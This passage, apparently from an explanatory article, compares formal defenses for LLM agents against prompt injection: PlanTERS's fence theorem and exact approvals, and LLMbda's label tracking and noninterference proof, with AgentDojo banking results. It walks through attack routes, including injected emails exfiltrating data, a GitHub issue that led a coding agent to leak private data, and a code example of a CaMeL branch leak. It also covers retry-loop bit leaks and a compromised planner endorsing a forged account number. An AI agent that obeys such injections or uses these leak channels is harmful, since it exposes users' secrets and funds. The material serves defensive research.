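The finite-state machine also leaves out the conditions in branches and loops and treats every branch as possible. The company can therefore require a search for duplicates before a payment, but it can't require the plan to pay only if the search finds nothing. A compromised planner could write a plan that runs the search and pays regardless of the result.

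Treating every branch as possible can also make the check too strict, because the checker may reject a plan for a path that could never occur. Nikolaou and colleagues accept these false alarms because they often lead to only one more round of planning.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Even a good plan can go wrong if the model carrying it out obeys an injection. Dongol addresses this with PlanTERS, a framework that applies relative security to agents. Researchers first developed relative security to study leaks from processors that run instructions before knowing whether a program needs them. PlanTERS compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same permission checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

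Its main positive result is the fence theorem. A fence takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted text. The theorem guarantees relative security for every plan under these conditions:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- Nothing restores those tools later.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, not a whole program.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on secrets or on whether earlier requests succeeded.
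- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or any refused requests.

If the agent might run forever, the model must also be unable to obey injections forever.

Dongol shows why the fence has to come so early with three agents that read an email from an attacker. Each plan includes a step called a lock, which revokes the tool for sending messages:

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
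|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early fence | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

The middle fence protects the new secret but not data from earlier sessions, because an injection can take effect as soon as the model reads it.

An assistant that handles many bills must get its tools back between bills. If it gets them back for the second bill while the first is still in the model's context, an injection in the first bill can make the model use them. Dongol therefore restores the tools only when the model starts a session with an empty context.

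A fence can also prevent useful work. The company's assistant has to read Acme's invoice before paying it, but a fence would take away the payment tool once the assistant does. Even an agent that refuses every request is relatively secure, and losing the payment tool doesn't count as a failure either, since the reference agent loses it too.

Dongol models a reported attack on a coding agent with access to GitHub. An issue in a public project contained instructions for the agent to collect private data and publish it in a pull request, a proposed change to the project. Revoking the tool for creating pull requests would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from proposing a fix for any issue it had just read.

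### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approvals let an agent act after it has read untrusted text. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, reads an email and approves a reply, and her approval allows the agent's next use of the sending tool. The email contains an instruction to send out Alice's private data, and the model follows it after she approves but before the plan sends her reply. Sending the data uses up the approval, so the system then refuses to send her reply.

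A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness. If the agent may send one message per run, an injection can use up that message before the plan sends its own. In Dongol's example, the limit works only when the plan sends its message before reading anything untrusted.

Approving an exact call is much safer. If Alice approves the full text of her reply, an injected call can go through only if it sends that same text. Dongol proves that this protects her against every injection that tries to send something, provided the model eventually stops following the injection.

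A small timing leak remains. If Alice's private data equals the reply she approved, the injected call sends the reply one step early, and an attacker who can measure the timing learns that the two are the same.

The company should therefore ask the owner to approve $480 to a specific account on a specific date, not just "a payment". An exact approval would also limit a compromised planner, because the software checks the payment against the approval, whoever planned it.

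### Dual-model agents with and without labels

Dongol also tests three simple versions of the dual-model design, using provenance labels like CaMeL's:

| Version | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan sends to the attacker. |
| Labels on values | Secure if refusals are invisible | The system refuses every message to the attacker that contains a private value, including the honest reply. |
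| Labels on values, with a plan that branches on an answer | Leaks | The plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the notes, but neither number carries a private label. |

The second version leaks if the attacker can see refused requests and their contents. The third shows that labels have to track a program's conditions as well as its values. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to do this, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

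### A hostile plan passes the comparison

Dongol assumes a trusted planner throughout. If a poisoned planner writes a plan that emails a PIN to the attacker, the reference agent runs the same plan and sends the same PIN. The real agent therefore leaks nothing more than the reference agent does, and counts as relatively secure.

A false account number on an invoice causes a similar problem. The reference agent doesn't obey instructions in the invoice, but still follows the plan, copies the number and pays the attacker. PlanTERS also leaves out attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so this payment would not count as a failure.

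Even for secrets, the basic definition can accept leaks it should reject. Suppose a plan lets strangers guess a PIN and tells them whether they are right, and an injection then makes the agent send the whole PIN. The basic definition accepts this leak because, for any two possible PINs, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects the leak, and the fence theorem satisfies it too.

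PlanTERS can still be useful if the company checks the plan separately. Dongol proves that if a plan by itself reveals at most a certain amount and the agent is relatively secure, injections cannot make the agent reveal more than that. But someone other than the planner would have to establish that limit.

### Two leaks in CaMeL's tracking

Labels that follow conditions are harder to get right than they seem. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the branch that actually runs. A program can use this to reveal a secret through a branch that doesn't run. For example, this program tells Acme whether a rival supplier charges more than $400, although the rival's price is secret:

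```
cheap = True
expensive = True
if rival_price > 400:
    cheap = False
if cheap:
    expensive = False
if expensive:
    send_email("Acme", "Your rival charges more than $400")
```

Both variables start out public. The labels then change as follows:

| Rival's price | After the first condition | After the second condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | `cheap` is False and secret | `expensive` is still True and public | Acme gets the email |
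| $350 | `cheap` is still True and public | `expensive` is False and public | Acme gets no email |

At $450, the second branch doesn't run, so `expensive` never gets a secret label. At $350, that branch runs, but `cheap` is still public. In both cases the final condition looks public, so CaMeL allows the email. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. A standard remedy is to stop the program when a secret condition is about to change something public.

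The second leak is the retry loop described earlier. Whether the policy blocks a program can reveal one bit of a secret, and the loop lets attackers repeat this until they have the whole secret. Each new attempt starts with clean labels, even though it depends on what happened in earlier ones.

Leaking a four-digit PIN at one bit per attempt would take about 14 attempts. Only a compromised planner has a reason to write such a series of programs. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the leak, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee.

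They also found that CaMeL can treat an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into text. This could matter even with an honest planner, because programs routinely insert values into messages.

### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to avoid these gaps. Every value has a label that records whether the value is trusted and whether it is secret. The language's rules combine labels as the program runs, including when a branch depends on a labeled value. The conversation with the model also has a label, and any code the model writes runs under that label. If the model has read a stranger's email in the same conversation, everything its code computes counts as untrusted.

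Their main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for the randomness of language models. Suppose two runs start with different PINs but are otherwise identical, and an attacker may see only public results. Let μ₁(q) be the probability that the first run finishes with the public result q, and μ₂(q) the corresponding probability for the second. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(q), adding up to at most 1, such that:

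μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₂(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q

If both runs always finish, μ₁ and μ₂ each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the attacker learns nothing. If some runs don't finish, the probabilities can differ slightly. For example, if at most 5% of runs fail to finish with either PIN, the probability of any public result differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two PINs.

The theorem, which the proof checker Lean has verified, applies to every program in the language, including code written by a model. A compromised planner therefore can't repeat the earlier example and hide a labeled PIN in a payment date. In the bank agent that Garby and colleagues built, `send_money` requires the recipient to have permission to read the amount, the subject and the date. A date calculated from the PIN would carry the PIN's label, so the program would stop before sending the payment.

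A planner could still write a program designed to fail when one bit of the PIN is 1. A supplier who noticed the missing payment would learn that bit. The company would have to limit failed runs as well as successful ones.

### When model-written code may endorse a value

Strict tracking would make some useful tasks impossible, because untrusted values could never reach tools that require trusted inputs. LLMbda therefore includes a command called `endorse`, the explicit reclassification step described earlier. This command weakens the guarantee about trust but not the one about secrets.

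The bank agent allows model-written code to use `endorse`. The planner writes its program before the agent reads any outside data, so an injection in an invoice can't influence what the planner chooses to endorse. Allowing it is reasonable if the planner is honest, but a compromised planner could endorse the account number on a forged invoice and pass it to `send_money`.

Garby and colleagues describe several ways to restrict the command:

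- The software can reject model-written code that contains it.
- A wrapper can add a permanent mark to every endorsed value and refuse to endorse the value again.
- The program can limit endorsement to a small, fixed set of values, such as the names of approved suppliers.

Even without any endorsements, checks based only on where a value came from have the same weakness here as in CaMeL and FIDES. They accept an account number that a poisoned planner writes directly into its program, as long as the planner's conversation contains only trusted text.

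The language would let the company treat the planner itself as untrusted by labeling the planner's conversation untrusted from the start. Everything the planner's code computed would then be untrusted too, and the code couldn't remove that label with `endorse`. Separate code that the company trusts could check the chosen supplier against the owner's list and endorse only a match. The published tests use a trusted planner, so they don't show how many tasks an agent with an untrusted planner could complete.

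### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested their agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each task and three runs of everything:

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Ordinary tasks solved without `endorse` | Attacks that succeeded with `endorse` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | Not tested | 2 of 432 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

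Only two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing `endorse` would block this payment, but it would also block a legitimate one based on the same file.

With its policies on, CaMeL scored 18 of 48 with each of GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, and the new agent solved many more tasks. But the new agent's policies are less strict than CaMeL's, and it can endorse values, so better tracking doesn't explain the whole difference. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points, because there were only 16 separate tasks.

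To avoid leaking secrets into later attempts, as CaMeL's retries can, the agent tests its program before it sees real data. In these practice runs, tools such as `send_money` do nothing, and reading a file returns placeholder text. The planner revises the program if a practice run fails, then writes a final version for the real account. The agent can't repair that version if the real data causes an error.

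### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs depend on correct labels. If the company treats its supplier list as trusted but the agent that reads email can edit the list, an attacker can add an account and pass every later check. Dongol gives a similar warning about a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

A proof about a policy also doesn't show that the policy is complete. In the LLMbda bank agent, `send_money` requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, while the tool for scheduling a future payment checks the amount but not the recipient. An attacker might therefore be able to redirect a scheduled payment even though the interpreter enforces every rule correctly. Garby and colleagues say they deliberately simplified the policies for a demonstration, but a real company could easily leave the same gap by accident.

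The interpreter must be sound, and everything around it must match the mathematical model. Garby and colleagues prove their interpreter correct, which is a considerable advantage over CaMeL. But the proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the language model, and their model of tools doesn't cover general interactions with outside services. PlanTERS assumes that every tool call and untrusted read goes through the permission checks one at a time. An agent with an unmonitored browser would break that assumption.

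Timing is another gap. LLMbda's theorem covers a program's results but not how long they take to produce, and the fence theorem also excludes timing. A supplier could still learn something from when a payment arrives, unless the company sends all payments on a fixed schedule.

Finally, an approval protects the company only if the owner reads it. Dongol treats approvals as trusted inputs, so the proof assumes the owner wants whatever she approves. If a compromised planner asks her to approve a $480 payment to "Acme" with the attacker's account number, she has to compare that number with a reliable record. If she approves it without checking, the software will enforce her approval and send exactly $480 to the attacker.
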